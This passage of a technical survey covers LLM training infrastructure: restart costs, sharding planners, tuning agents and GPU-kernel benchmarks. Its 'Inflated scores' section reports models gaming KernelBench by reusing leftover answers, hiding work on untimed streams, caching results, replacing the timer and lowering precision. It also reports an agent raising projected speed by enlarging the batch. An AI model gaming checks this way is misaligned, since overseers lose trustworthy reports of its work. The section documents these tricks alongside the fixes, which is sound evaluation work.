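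At these prices, 40 restarts from step 200,500 cost at least $48,000, counting about 20 repeated steps each time. Going back to step 200,000 cost about $6,000. The K2-Horizon team let the monitor repeat the same restart so that an engineer would notice and choose how far to go back. An agent could make that choice at any hour, and preventing one such series of restarts would save enough money to pay for a lot of monitoring.

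### What small models can show

Running six 500-step branches of the K2-Horizon model for each of two options would cost $60,000. Training a 162-million-parameter model from start to finish on the usual 20 tokens per parameter takes about two H100-hours, or $7. Tests on small models would be a good substitute if the same instabilities appeared in them.

Some instabilities seen in large models also appear in small ones. Wortsman and colleagues trained models of different sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. At high rates, the small models' attention logits grew and their output logits drifted, and QK-Norm and z-loss fixed these problems, as they had in large models. The team then used the trend in the largest attention logit to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01, and it diverged when they trained it.

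They also found a poorly documented problem with the constant ε in Adam's update. It is usually 10⁻⁸, and typical gradients shrank towards this size as models grew. A gradient equal to ε gives an update only half as large as it should be. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

| Instability | Evidence from smaller models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attention logits | Appears at high learning rates | Yes, and the trend predicted a larger failure |
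| Drifting output logits | Appears even with 2.4 million parameters | Yes, and z-loss works at both scales |
| Adam's ε too large | Trend across model sizes | Probably, though the test stopped at 4.8 billion parameters |
| Fast loss spikes | Researchers can provoke them with 162 million parameters | The symptom does; the cause may differ |
| A spike at a particular step of a large run | None | No |

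So small tests can show something about large runs. An evaluator could give an agent a small unstable model, ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and branch the run dozens of times to check the answer. But Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, and they had to raise the learning rate to see it. PaLM's smaller versions had no spikes under their normal settings. An evaluator can use a small model to provoke instabilities that researchers already understand, but a large run could still fail in some new way.

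### Reinforcement-learning runs

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high reward. These runs are harder to judge from their curves than pretraining runs. A falling loss in pretraining is a good sign, but a rising reward may mean only that the model is exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

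Another common failure is entropy collapse, in which the model's answers lose their variety. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question and train the model to favor the better ones. If all the answers are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The smallest K2-Horizon model collapsed this way when the team applied its mathematics training to a late checkpoint, so they alternated mathematics with coding instead.

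PaLM's remedy doesn't transfer directly to a run in which the model generates much of its own training data. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint changes the answers the model generates next, so there is no fixed series of batches to skip.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, built a test from 779 such runs on an arithmetic task, each on eight GPUs. They injected 16 types of fault, including inflated rewards, frozen updates and broken tool calls. Their own system detected faults with an F1 score (which combines missed faults and false alarms) of 88 percent for obvious faults and 74 percent for subtle ones. Its score for naming the type of fault fell from 86 percent for obvious faults to 42 percent for subtle ones. The system's agent then tried to repair runs and succeeded in 46 percent of cases.

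Only 11 of the 779 runs were healthy, which is too few for a good estimate of how often the system would interfere with a run that needed no help. But the runs averaged 29 training steps, so adding healthy ones would take little compute. An evaluator could also repeat every case several times with and without the agent's repair, which is rarely possible in pretraining a large model.

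## Alpa and its successors: search algorithms against language models for choosing a sharding plan

Engineers choose the sharding plan before a run starts. A poor plan slows down every step, but engineers can time a plan in a few dozen steps, so comparing two plans is much easier than judging a rollback. Choosing is hard because there are so many plans. In *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, Raina, Razaghi and colleagues (2026) count about 10,000 valid ones for a mixture-of-experts model on 64 GPUs, and only a small fraction of these are fast and fit in memory.

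### Three plans for a 70-billion-parameter model

Let t, p and d be the degrees of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, b the number of sequences in a micro-batch, and r the share of layers whose activations the GPUs recompute. On N GPUs, the problem is to

minimize the step time T(t, p, d, b, r)
subject to t × p × d = N and memory per GPU ≤ capacity.

Expert and context parallelism add two more degrees. The total batch stays fixed, because changing it changes how the model learns.

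This example trains a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers on 64 H100s in eight nodes, using a batch of 256 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Eight GPUs need about a second of arithmetic per sequence, so all 64 need at least 32 seconds per step. One layer's activations for one sequence take up about 2.3 GB, or 0.13 GB if the GPU keeps only the layer's input and recomputes the rest. Recomputing every layer repeats the whole forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic and raises the minimum step time to 43 seconds. All three plans below use micro-batches of one sequence and shard at least the optimizer state.

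| Plan | Weights, gradients, optimizer | Activations | Total per GPU | Estimated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tensor 8, data 8, no recomputation | 48 GB | 23 GB | 71 GB | 43 s |
| B: pipeline 8, data 8, no recomputation | 48 GB | 183 GB | 231 GB | does not fit |
| C: data 64, everything sharded, full recomputation | 17.5 GB | 13 GB | 31 GB | 43 s |

Plan A barely fits if the eight GPUs in a node also split the activations. Its all-reduces add a third of a second per sequence.

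Plan B runs out of memory. Each GPU holds only ten layers, but the first stage starts eight micro-batches before the first one comes back, so it has to keep 80 layers' worth of activations. Full recomputation would cut the total to 61 GB, but the GPUs would be idle 18 percent of the time ((8−1)/(32+8−1)), and a step would take 52 seconds. Using micro-batches of two sequences would raise the idle share to 30 percent, because there would be only 16 of them.

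In plan C, each GPU processes four sequences in turn. For each sequence, it collects the weights twice and passes on the gradients once. This communication takes about 34 seconds per step at 50 GB per second, but it can overlap with the arithmetic. The plan also leaves memory free. If the GPUs used that memory to keep the activations of 16 layers instead of recomputing them, a step would take about 41 seconds, and plan C would be the fastest.

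But if half of plan A's communication overlapped with arithmetic, plan A would take 37 seconds and be the fastest. So the choice depends on details that a rough estimate leaves out. Raina and colleagues found that a plan like C was best for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 of AMD's MI325X GPUs, which have 256 GB of memory each.

Trying every configuration on real hardware is expensive. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hugging Face study that tested 3,306 configurations of Llama models on up to 512 H100s. Nearly half ran out of memory, and the study cost about $469,000.

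### How Alpa searches

An automatic planner takes a model's definition and a description of the cluster and returns a plan that a training library can run (*Tangram*, 2026). The best-known planner is *Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022), which decides how to divide the model into pipeline stages separately from how to split the operations inside each stage.

Inside a stage, each operation can be split in several ways. For a matrix multiplication, the GPUs can divide the rows of the first matrix, the columns of the second, or the dimension they sum over, which then requires an all-reduce. If one operation leaves its output in a layout that the next can't use, the GPUs must convert it. Alpa minimizes

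Σ c(v, s_v) + Σ R(s_v, s_u),

where s_v is the option chosen for operation v, c is its cost, and R is the cost of converting between the layouts of neighbouring operations v and u. The cheapest option for each operation alone may not give the cheapest plan. If an operation costs 2 milliseconds in one layout and 3 in another, but converting the first for the next operation costs 4, the second is better. Integer programming finds the combination with the lowest total. To estimate the cost of communication, Alpa divides the bytes by the bandwidth of the link. It ignores the cost of arithmetic, because every option divides the heavy operations evenly.

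Alpa then chooses the stages. If they take t₁ to t_p and there are m micro-batches, a step takes

t₁ + … + t_p + (m − 1) × (the slowest stage's time).

Suppose four layers take 1, 1, 1 and 3 milliseconds per micro-batch, and there are eight micro-batches. Splitting them into two stages of two layers gives stage times of 2 and 4 milliseconds, so a step takes 6 + 7 × 4 = 34 milliseconds. Putting the first three layers in one stage and the fourth in the other gives two stages of 3 milliseconds, so a step takes 6 + 7 × 3 = 27 milliseconds.

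A large model has too many possible divisions to check one by one, so Alpa uses dynamic programming. It limits how long the slowest stage can take and finds the best way to place the last few layers on every possible number of GPUs. It then adds earlier layers, reusing the results it already has, and repeats the whole process for other limits. It also estimates each candidate stage's memory use and rejects the stage if its weights and activations don't fit, which would exclude plan B.

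Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on 64 V100 GPUs in eight nodes. On GPT-style models of up to 39 billion parameters, it matched Megatron-LM running with the best settings they could find, and was slightly faster at several sizes. On mixture-of-experts models, it was 3.5 times as fast as Microsoft's DeepSpeed library on two nodes and 9.7 times as fast on four. But that version of DeepSpeed had no pipeline parallelism for these models, and the links between nodes were slow, at about 3 GB per second, so the gap would probably be much smaller on a modern cluster. Alpa also reached 80 percent of ideal scaling on four nodes for an image model with very uneven layers, for which nobody had designed a plan by hand.

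Planning for the largest GPT model took 40 minutes. Compiling and timing candidate stages took almost all of that time, and the dynamic programming took under two seconds.

Even for ordinary models, a planner can beat a rule of thumb. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes ConfigTuner, which chose the same plan as Alpa for a 39-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, with tensor and pipeline degrees both 4. That plan ran 17 percent faster than the one that followed Megatron-LM's usual advice to fill each node with tensor parallelism.

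### What later planners changed

Alpa doesn't choose the number of micro-batches or plan for overlap between communication and computation, though both matter on current clusters. It also requires every array's size to be fixed in advance, which rules out normal expert routing. Later planners fill some of Alpa's gaps. *HARP* (2025) and *Tangram* plan for clusters with several types of GPU. *AutoScout* (2026) also tunes Megatron-LM's micro-batch size, recomputation and communication settings.

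Meta's AutoParallel, described by Wang and colleagues, chooses a layout for every operation in the forward and backward passes. The number of options grows quickly as the GPUs are grouped at more levels. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an exact solver needed 30 minutes with three levels of grouping, and with four it could not set up the problem within an hour. An approximate solver found equally good plans wherever the exact one finished, and took under four minutes in total with four levels.

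On up to 128 H100s, AutoParallel was faster than expert-written recipes in nine of 14 setups, by up to 18.3 percent, and at most 3.6 percent slower in the others. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama on 128 GPUs, it was 1.8 percent slower. These differences partly reflect how the two systems compile and schedule the work. In a cleaner comparison that used the same software throughout, training on sequences of 32,000 tokens was 51 percent faster with a plan made for that length than with one made for 2,048 tokens, and planning took less than 40 seconds.

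Wang and colleagues timed 11 plans for the same GPUs and compared the results with the rankings from AutoParallel's cost model. The plan that the model ranked first was the fastest, but the one it ranked second came fifth and was 17 percent slower than the actual second-fastest plan. They suspect this is partly because the model ignores overlap, which also determines the choice between plans A and C above.

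The user still sets how the GPUs are grouped and writes the expert routing by hand. AutoParallel doesn't use pipeline parallelism, so its search would not include plan B.

### Do large-model teams use planners?

Most published accounts describe tuning by hand. According to the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), engineers list combinations, keep tensor parallelism inside nodes, adjust the number of micro-batches, check memory in dry runs and then profile promising plans on the large cluster. The report estimates that this takes seven days for each model and cluster, and argues for a more systematic search.

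The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of what such profiling can find. Training was slower than the team had predicted, and changing the plan raised throughput per GPU by 174 percent. The final plan used pipeline parallelism of 16, expert parallelism of 8 and no tensor parallelism. The original plan ran under network constraints, so most other teams should expect a smaller gain.

Wang and colleagues agree that planners haven't replaced hand-written recipes. Many planners need their own software to run the plan, and their output is hard to inspect and combines badly with compilers and recomputation. Google's GSPMD is a widely used compromise: engineers specify the layout of a few arrays, and the software works out the rest. The leading companies publish little about their current methods, so some may have good planners of their own.

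Hand-tuning also makes financial sense for a very large run. Llama 3's 54 days on 16,384 GPUs came to about 21 million GPU-hours. A plan 2 percent slower than the experts' would have wasted about 425,000 GPU-hours, worth more than a million dollars, which would pay for many weeks of an engineer's time. Planners are more useful to teams that train many smaller models and can't spend a week tuning each one.

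### Language models that write or tune the plan

In *Improving Parallel Program Performance with LLM Optimizers via Agent-System Interfaces*, Wei, Nie and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write mappers, the parts of a parallel program that decide which processor runs each task and which memory holds its data. They designed a small language for writing mappers and turned the system's error messages into plain explanations and suggestions. GPT-4o used this feedback to revise its mapper after each run.

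Ten rounds took about ten minutes. The best mapper from five attempts matched or beat the expert's on all nine programs, by up to 34 percent. On average, ten rounds gave 3.8 times the performance that OpenTuner, a conventional tuner, reached after 1,000 rounds. OpenTuner received only the running time, with a penalty for failures, so the richer feedback given to the language model may explain much of the difference.

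GPT-4o needed the small language. It wrote none of ten test mappers correctly in C++, but it wrote all ten correctly in the small language when it could revise them. Current agents probably need less help. The programs were scientific simulations and matrix multiplications on one machine with four old P100 GPUs, so the experiment supports the general approach but doesn't show that an agent can plan a training run.

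*ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses for real training jobs. The agent starts from a working configuration, reads the training library's source code, proposes an explanation for the slowness, changes one setting and times a short run. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 64 H100s, it dropped context parallelism and switched to a faster attention kernel, which raised throughput by 26 percent over NVIDIA's benchmark recipe. The search used 133 GPU-hours, about as much as the faster configuration saves in eight hours of training.

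They also compared ATTUNE with other tuners on two mixture-of-experts models. Each tuner had the same budget and ran three searches per model. The table gives average gains over the public recipe, with the average number of test runs in parentheses.

| Tuner | MiniMax-M2, 64 GPUs | GLM-4.5, 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% (13) | 34% (8) |
| OptiCo, agents limited to 11 settings | 22% (26) | 0% (23) |
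| Bayesian optimization with a memory check | 56% (23) | 4% (14) |
| Random search | 33% (38) | 8% (23) |

ATTUNE clearly searches more efficiently than these methods. But its starting recipe for MiniMax-M2 was poor, because it had been written for reinforcement learning on twice as many GPUs and kept the optimizer state in slow CPU memory. When ATTUNE started from recipes that vendors had tuned for the same hardware, it gained 7 percent on a 405-billion-parameter Llama and nothing on Mixtral 8x22B.

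Part of ATTUNE's advantage comes from being able to change anything. When Fan and colleagues restricted the same agent to OptiCo's 11 settings, it fell far behind on one test model but tied on another. They also hid the logs and profiles from it, and the average gain fell from 88 to 73 percent on one model and from 49.4 to 47.5 percent on the other. With five searches each, neither difference was statistically significant. Reading error messages and profiles probably helps, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

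The agent was less thorough than a planner would be. In all three searches on GLM-4.5, it should have followed its instructions to switch on recomputation and retry a plan that had run out of memory. It did so in only one search, which gained 55 percent, while the others gained 22 and 25 percent. A planner that included recomputation among its options would have checked the plan with recomputation automatically.

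An agent that is free to change the training setup can also change what the model learns without causing an error. One setting that appears to affect only communication also makes the GPUs add up gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. Another makes a mixture-of-experts model faster by dropping tokens. A program outside ATTUNE's agent therefore refuses changes known to affect learning and compares the loss at the first step with the original recipe's. In tests, it passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 forbidden configurations, but it missed nine of 14 faults in the code. One was a skipped gradient reduction, which doesn't change the first loss. Another was a loss mask shifted by one token, which changes the first loss by only 2 percent, less than the 5 percent the program tolerates. Plans from AutoParallel carry less of this risk because its rules allow only layouts that give the same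 result apart from rounding.

### An agent and a planner on the same cluster

ATTUNE's comparison doesn't include a planner with a cost model. The closest comparison comes from AMD, where Raina and colleagues used several methods to plan the training of Mixtral 8x22B on the same four nodes (32 GPUs). One method was a planner they wrote in the style of Galvatron, an existing planner, and it checked all 530 plans in its space. Some methods scored plans with a simulation. Others timed parts of the model on real GPUs and used those timings to calculate the speed of the whole cluster.

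| Method | How it scored plans | Projected tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's tuning agent | Timing on GPUs | 4,698 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Timing on GPUs | 4,275 |
| Planner, all 530 plans | Simulation | 3,656 |
| AMD's tuning agent | Simulation | 3,445 |

The agent's best result is 28 percent above the planner's, but the agent had a better cost model. When both used the simulation, the planner's result was 6 percent higher. Raina and colleagues attribute the 28 percent gap to the cost model rather than the search. Since the two cost models may also score the same plan differently, the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much faster the agent's plan would run.

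A fairer test would have let the planner use the GPU timings too. Timing all 530 plans at about 25 GPU-minutes each would have taken roughly 220 GPU-hours and cost around $600. No published study seems to have timed an agent's plans against an established planner's on the same full cluster, so it is still unclear which chooses better sharding plans.

### Agents that call a planner

An agent can work with a planner instead of replacing it, as AMD's does by calling a cost model as a tool. A fixed program first tries 12 plans, changing one kind of setting at a time. The language model then reads the results and proposes combinations. A memory formula rejects plans that won't fit in memory, and the cost model scores the rest. In one search, the formula eliminated seven of 30 plans, and the whole search took about 30 minutes on one node.

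In that search, the fixed program reached a projected 4,036 tokens per second per GPU, and the language model's first proposal reached 4,908. The proposal combined small micro-batches, no recomputation and a faster library for sending tokens to experts. But the agent's instructions already listed that library as the top priority, with an expected gain of about 35 percent, and recommended avoiding recomputation where memory allowed. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the engineers who wrote the instructions.

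On the real cluster, the plan ran at 4,402, 27 percent faster than AMD's published result. Part of the gain came from the agent's plan using 8-bit arithmetic, while the published one used 16-bit.

A cost model that scores only speed can also lead an agent to change the training itself. On DeepSeek-V3 with 1,024 GPUs, AMD's agent raised projected throughput by 50 percent, mostly by making the total batch eight times larger. A larger batch can change how well the model learns, and ATTUNE would have rejected this change.

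How well the combination works depends on the language model. *ArchAgent* (Emani and Manjusha, 2026) tested a similar arrangement in which language models propose AI hardware designs and a fixed formula scores them. In 50 evaluations, one model's designs averaged 1.71 times the performance of the reference system, while a weaker model's averaged 0.87 times, worse than no search at all. Simple hill climbing reached 1.61 times.

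It would make more sense for the planner to search every sharding plan it can represent and for the agent to start from the best few. The agent could time those plans on the cluster, correct the cost model where its predictions were wrong, and run the planner again. It could then work on kernels and other settings outside the planner's search space. This would make a forgotten combination like the one on GLM-4.5 less likely, and the agent would use its few expensive test runs on plans that at least fit in memory.

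## KernelBench and its successors: the nearest skill that is widely tested

Under any sharding plan, each GPU's speed depends on its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Researchers test language models on kernels more often than on most other parts of training infrastructure, because a script can check a kernel's output and speed within seconds.

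### What limits a kernel's speed

A GPU's main memory is slow compared with its arithmetic units, but the chip also has a small, much faster memory close to those units. Optimizing a kernel mostly means moving less data between the two memories and calculating while the data moves.

Fusion can reduce data movement by combining several operations in one kernel. Suppose a model adds a bias to an array of 8,192 × 8,192 16-bit numbers, applies an activation function and then scales the result. Three separate kernels would each read the 134 MB array from main memory and write it back, moving 805 MB in total. A fused kernel reads and writes the array once, moving 268 MB. On NVIDIA's B200, which moves 8 TB per second, the minimum time falls from 0.10 to 0.03 milliseconds.

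Tiling helps when an operation uses the same numbers many times. To multiply two matrices of that size, a naive kernel fetches a whole row and a whole column for each result, a total of 2.2 TB if nothing is cached. A tiled kernel that loads blocks of 128 × 128 numbers into the fast memory can use each number 128 times before discarding it, which cuts the traffic to 17 GB.

The roofline model gives a lower limit on a kernel's running time:

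T = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) work through a matrix multiplication followed by an addition on a B200 GPU. The kernel has to move 126 MB, which takes 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds, so no kernel can finish sooner. Fusing more operations into a compute-bound kernel like this one saves little time. The programmer can speed it up only by keeping the tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices, busier.

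### KernelBench

The test that most later work builds on is from February 2025. In the setup that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, describe, a model receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster version. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse, and level 3 has 50 complete networks, such as AlexNet. A script compares the new code's output with PyTorch's on five random inputs and times both. The score is

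fast_p = (problems with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch) / (all problems).

If a model attempts four problems, gets one wrong and solves the other three with speedups of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.5, its fast₀ is 75 percent, its fast₁ is 50 percent and its fast₂ is 25 percent.

The early scores were low. DeepSeek R1 had a fast₁ of 12 percent on level 1, 36 percent on level 2 and 2 percent on level 3. Feedback from the compiler and profiler raised its scores to 43 percent on level 1 and 72 percent on level 2.

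By May 2026, models found it harder to write a fast kernel than a correct one. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, and the best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct kernels for 98.4 percent of the problems. Its kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules, but 0.88 times as fast under stricter rules. Under the stricter rules, only 53 percent of problems had a kernel that beat PyTorch.

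Most of the drop came from a fairer baseline. KernelBench's 32-bit PyTorch code multiplied matrices without the tensor cores, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by changing the one setting that switches them on. Large training runs mostly use 16-bit arithmetic, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. In 16-bit, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on level 2. The models also had to write each kernel without feedback, so agents that can revise their work would probably do better.

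However, PyTorch isn't a very demanding baseline. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating roofline limits, puts the limit at 4.3 times PyTorch's speed on level 1 and 54.6 times on level 3. These limits assume ideal fusion, so real kernels may never reach them. The baseline also ran without PyTorch's compiler, which fuses many operations automatically.

### Inflated scores and tighter checks

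The best-known inflated results came from the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in early 2025. Its public archive contains about 30,000 kernels written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). Some of the kernels gamed the test. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that Sakana's researchers later demonstrated kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some returned stored answers for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about the weights.

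KernelBench made several such tricks possible. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, reports that the script ran PyTorch first and left the correct answer in GPU memory. The tested kernel then received the same block of memory for its output, so it could calculate only part of the answer and still pass. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found that its model moved work to a second stream, a separate queue of GPU tasks that the timer didn't measure. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but every test input was positive, so GPT-5.5's kernel could return the input unchanged, and it scored a speedup of 374 times.

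| Trick | Why it worked | Tighter check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate only part of the output | The memory already held the answer | Run the tested kernel before PyTorch | *Kevin* |
| Move work to a second stream | The timer watched only the main one | Wait for every stream to finish | *CUDA-L1* |
| Return the input unchanged | All test inputs were positive | Add negative, larger and tiny inputs | Zhang and colleagues |
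| Store the answer and return it when timed | The timing loop repeated the same call | Change the memory addresses each time | Lin and colleagues |
| Replace the timing function | The kernel's code could reach it | Verify the function before and after | Lin and colleagues |
| Calculate in 16 bits instead of 32 | The check tolerated large errors | Allow smaller errors | Lin and colleagues |

Sakana also responded with a stricter test. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varies the test conditions and uses a language model to screen out incorrect kernels before they run. Kernels from Sakana's agent still beat PyTorch on some practical tasks, including backward passes.

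Models still try to game these tests. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5 percent of their agents' submissions for this, most often because the agents had lowered the precision. Tighter checks seem to catch most of these attempts, though. Zhang and colleagues had two models audit the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under the study's rules, and only four were confirmed as cheats.

In a training run, a kernel that is correct only on the test inputs would be worse than a slow one. The race condition that OpGuard helped find had been in PyTorch for seven years, so passing a benchmark's tests is weak evidence that a kernel is safe for a long run.

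### Real workloads, hardware limits and new chips

KernelBench's networks are old and its array sizes are invented. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses inputs that kernels received while three language models served real user prompts. It has 1,600 workloads for eight types of kernel, and it compares agents' kernels with those in an expert-written library, rather than with PyTorch, wherever the library has an equivalent. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 2025 models tested, wrote correct kernels in 83.9 percent of cases. But for attention, the agents' kernels ran at less than half the speed of the experts' kernels on most workloads.

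GPT-5 did better when it could leave details to a compiler. For one matrix multiplication, it wrote a kernel that took 0.11 milliseconds in Triton, a language that handles much of the memory management automatically, and one that took 0.5 milliseconds in CUDA, NVIDIA's lower-level language. The Triton compiler chose the B200 GPU's newest tensor-core instructions, while GPT-5 used older ones in its CUDA code.

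SOL-ExecBench, from NVIDIA, scores kernels by how near they come to the roofline limit. Its 235 problems come from 124 recent models, and 46 of them are backward passes, which only training needs. If T_k is the kernel's time, T_b the baseline's and T_SOL the limit, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

If the hardware limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. NVIDIA's agents had a median score of 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline, so on a typical problem they closed about 63 percent of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. The speedup over PyTorch doesn't by itself show how close a kernel is to the limit. In Lin and colleagues' data, the two were almost unrelated, and a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still more than ten times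 slower than the hardware allows.

Agents may have learned to program NVIDIA's chips mainly from the large amount of public code for them. *KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents do without such code to learn from, using new accelerators with their own instruction sets. The agent gets a compiler, a simulator and hardware documentation it can search. It has to write code close to the machine's own instructions, and can revise it after each error. According to the summary in *Contour* (2026), the best agents sometimes wrote correct kernels with competitive speed. In *MaxKernel* (2026), which uses Google's better-documented TPUs, agents made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast as the reference code, compared with 2.02 times for human experts' versions. The newest test, *KernelShift* (2026), takes 99 kernels from open-source projects and hides the workloads from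 the agent.

The best results on NVIDIA's chips come from a system that changes the agent's tools. In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents write kernels in a language where they specify which part of the GPU does what and when. A compiler checks each program before it runs and reports where any problem is. Their agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a clustering kernel from scratch three times with this system and three times in CUDA. The median CAKE kernel was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned expert version, and the median CUDA kernel was 0.93 times as fast. The ranges overlap, so three runs each don't establish the size of the advantage. Even in CUDA, the agent came close to expert level after less than four hours of work in the median run.

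The same system produced an attention kernel for serving Kimi K3 that was on average 2.05 times as fast as the official one, whose source code the agent could not see. It also matched or beat 10 of 11 established expert kernels and reached 96.5 percent of the speed of the remaining one.

### Kernels that communicate

Most of these tests use one GPU. Two 2026 benchmarks cover kernels that send data between GPUs, and models did considerably worse on them.

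Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) gives a model PyTorch code that calls NVIDIA's NCCL library for communication. The model has to replace that code with a kernel that moves data directly over the links inside a node. The best model solved fewer than a third of the 87 problems, though a few generated kernels were faster than anything publicly available.

*CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests communication between nodes. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 solved 57.4 percent of the 101 tasks and reached at least 95 percent of the experts' speed on 30.7 percent. Feedback helped here too. With several attempts at about the same total cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66.3 percent and reached the experts' speed on 45.5 percent.

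Many of the failures on CommBench came from gaps in the models' knowledge of a library. One task required an all-to-all written with MSCCL++, a specialised communication library. No model's code compiled, mostly because it called functions that don't exist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got four more attempts, with error messages, and made up a different file name each time. An agent working in a real codebase could look up the names in the library's files, so CommBench probably understates what agents can do.

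The roofline formula also needs a third term for these kernels, the bytes sent divided by the speed of the link. An all-reduce of a 134 MB array over eight GPUs takes at least a millisecond at 225 GB per second, while a B200 can read the array from its own memory in 0.02 milliseconds. Arora (2026) reports in *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?* that from the A100 to the B200, 16-bit arithmetic became 7.2 times faster, but communication became only three times faster inside a node and twice as fast between nodes. If an A100 cluster spent 20 percent of each step waiting for traffic between nodes and the rest on arithmetic, the same job on B200s would spend 47 percent of each step waiting.

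*CUCo* (2026) describes an agent that redesigns computation and communication together. It first makes a correct version and then searches for faster ones, with speedups of up to 1.57 times on four multi-GPU workloads.

### What a faster kernel is worth

If a kernel takes up a share f of a training step and becomes s times as fast, the whole step becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. For a kernel that takes 20 percent of the step, doubling its speed gives 1/0.9, or 1.11. Even an infinitely fast kernel would give only 1.25. A gain of 1.11 is still worth a lot in a large run. It would have saved about a tenth of Llama 3's 21 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million to $6.4 million at the prices used above.

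The gain shrinks if communication is the bottleneck. Suppose a step has 10 seconds of computation, including two in this kernel, and 9.5 seconds of communication that runs at the same time. Doubling the kernel's speed cuts the computation to 9 seconds, but the step takes 9.5 because it has to wait for communication, so it is only 1.05 times as fast. If communication took 10 seconds, the faster kernel would save nothing.

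Communication that can't overlap with computation has a similar effect. Ma and colleagues cite a production mixture-of-experts model in which communication took 43.6 percent of the forward pass. If a kernel takes 20 percent of the remaining time, it accounts for 11 percent of the whole pass, and doubling its speed makes the pass 1.06 times as fast.

Measurements from serving systems also show large changes in kernel speed having small effects overall. Ye and colleagues' agent cut the time of one set of matrix kernels by 18 to 23 percent. A 120-billion-parameter model then produced up to 7.6 percent more output on one GPU, but when the model was split over four GPUs, the difference was within measurement noise. In Xing and colleagues' test, a normalization kernel that took 43 percent longer made whole requests only 0.5 percent slower. Measuring a kernel's effect on overall speed therefore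 requires timing it inside the full system. *FastKernels* (2026) does this for communication kernels in models that use tensor parallelism, and RSIBench-Infra measures whole systems.

### Kernel skill and cluster skill

Kernel scores are useful evidence about how well an agent could tune a working run. An engineer choosing a sharding plan, like one writing a kernel, has to work out whether arithmetic, memory or the links between devices limit speed, and how much communication can overlap with computation. Part of ATTUNE's gain on a 70-billion-parameter model came from switching to a faster attention kernel. Diagnosing a jump in the loss can also require reading a kernel, if a bug there might be the cause.

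Some evidence also suggests that skill on one GPU carries over to several. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 rank in that order both on speed in KernelBench-Verified and on correct first attempts in CommBench. If the two skills were unrelated, the orders of these four models would match one time in 24. But both tests involve writing short programs without feedback, and Claude and Gemini overtook GPT-5.5 on CommBench when spending was equal.

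The scores are much weaker evidence of how well an agent can diagnose failures. In a kernel test, the agent knows which code to improve and has a reference that defines the right answer. But when a cluster slows down, an engineer must first work out whether the problem is in a kernel, a network card or the data loader.

Mistakes also waste far less compute in kernel writing than in large training runs. SOL-ExecBench runs a kernel 180 times to time it on one workload, which takes about a fifth of a second for a one-millisecond kernel. The median restart in Beam's pretraining used about 1,000 GPU-hours. An agent that solves kernel problems by trying a hundred versions would need a different method on a large training run.

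Kernel tests include small versions of some cluster failures. In one CommBench task, GPT-5.5's kernel hung because the part that waits for data ran before the part that supplies it, much as GPUs hang when they call collective operations in different orders. But the test harness stops a hung program, and the cause is known to be in the agent's own code. SOL-ExecBench fixes the GPU's clock speed and clears its cache before each measurement, which makes the timings fair but removes the kind of variation an engineer has to recognise when looking for a straggler.

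## RSIBench-Infra: agents speeding up real training and serving systems

Making one kernel faster often does little to speed up the system around it. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published RSIBench-Infra in November 2026 to test whether agents can speed up whole systems. An agent has eight hours to speed up a training or serving job that already runs. The agent can change any of the software, from the launch settings down to individual GPU instructions.

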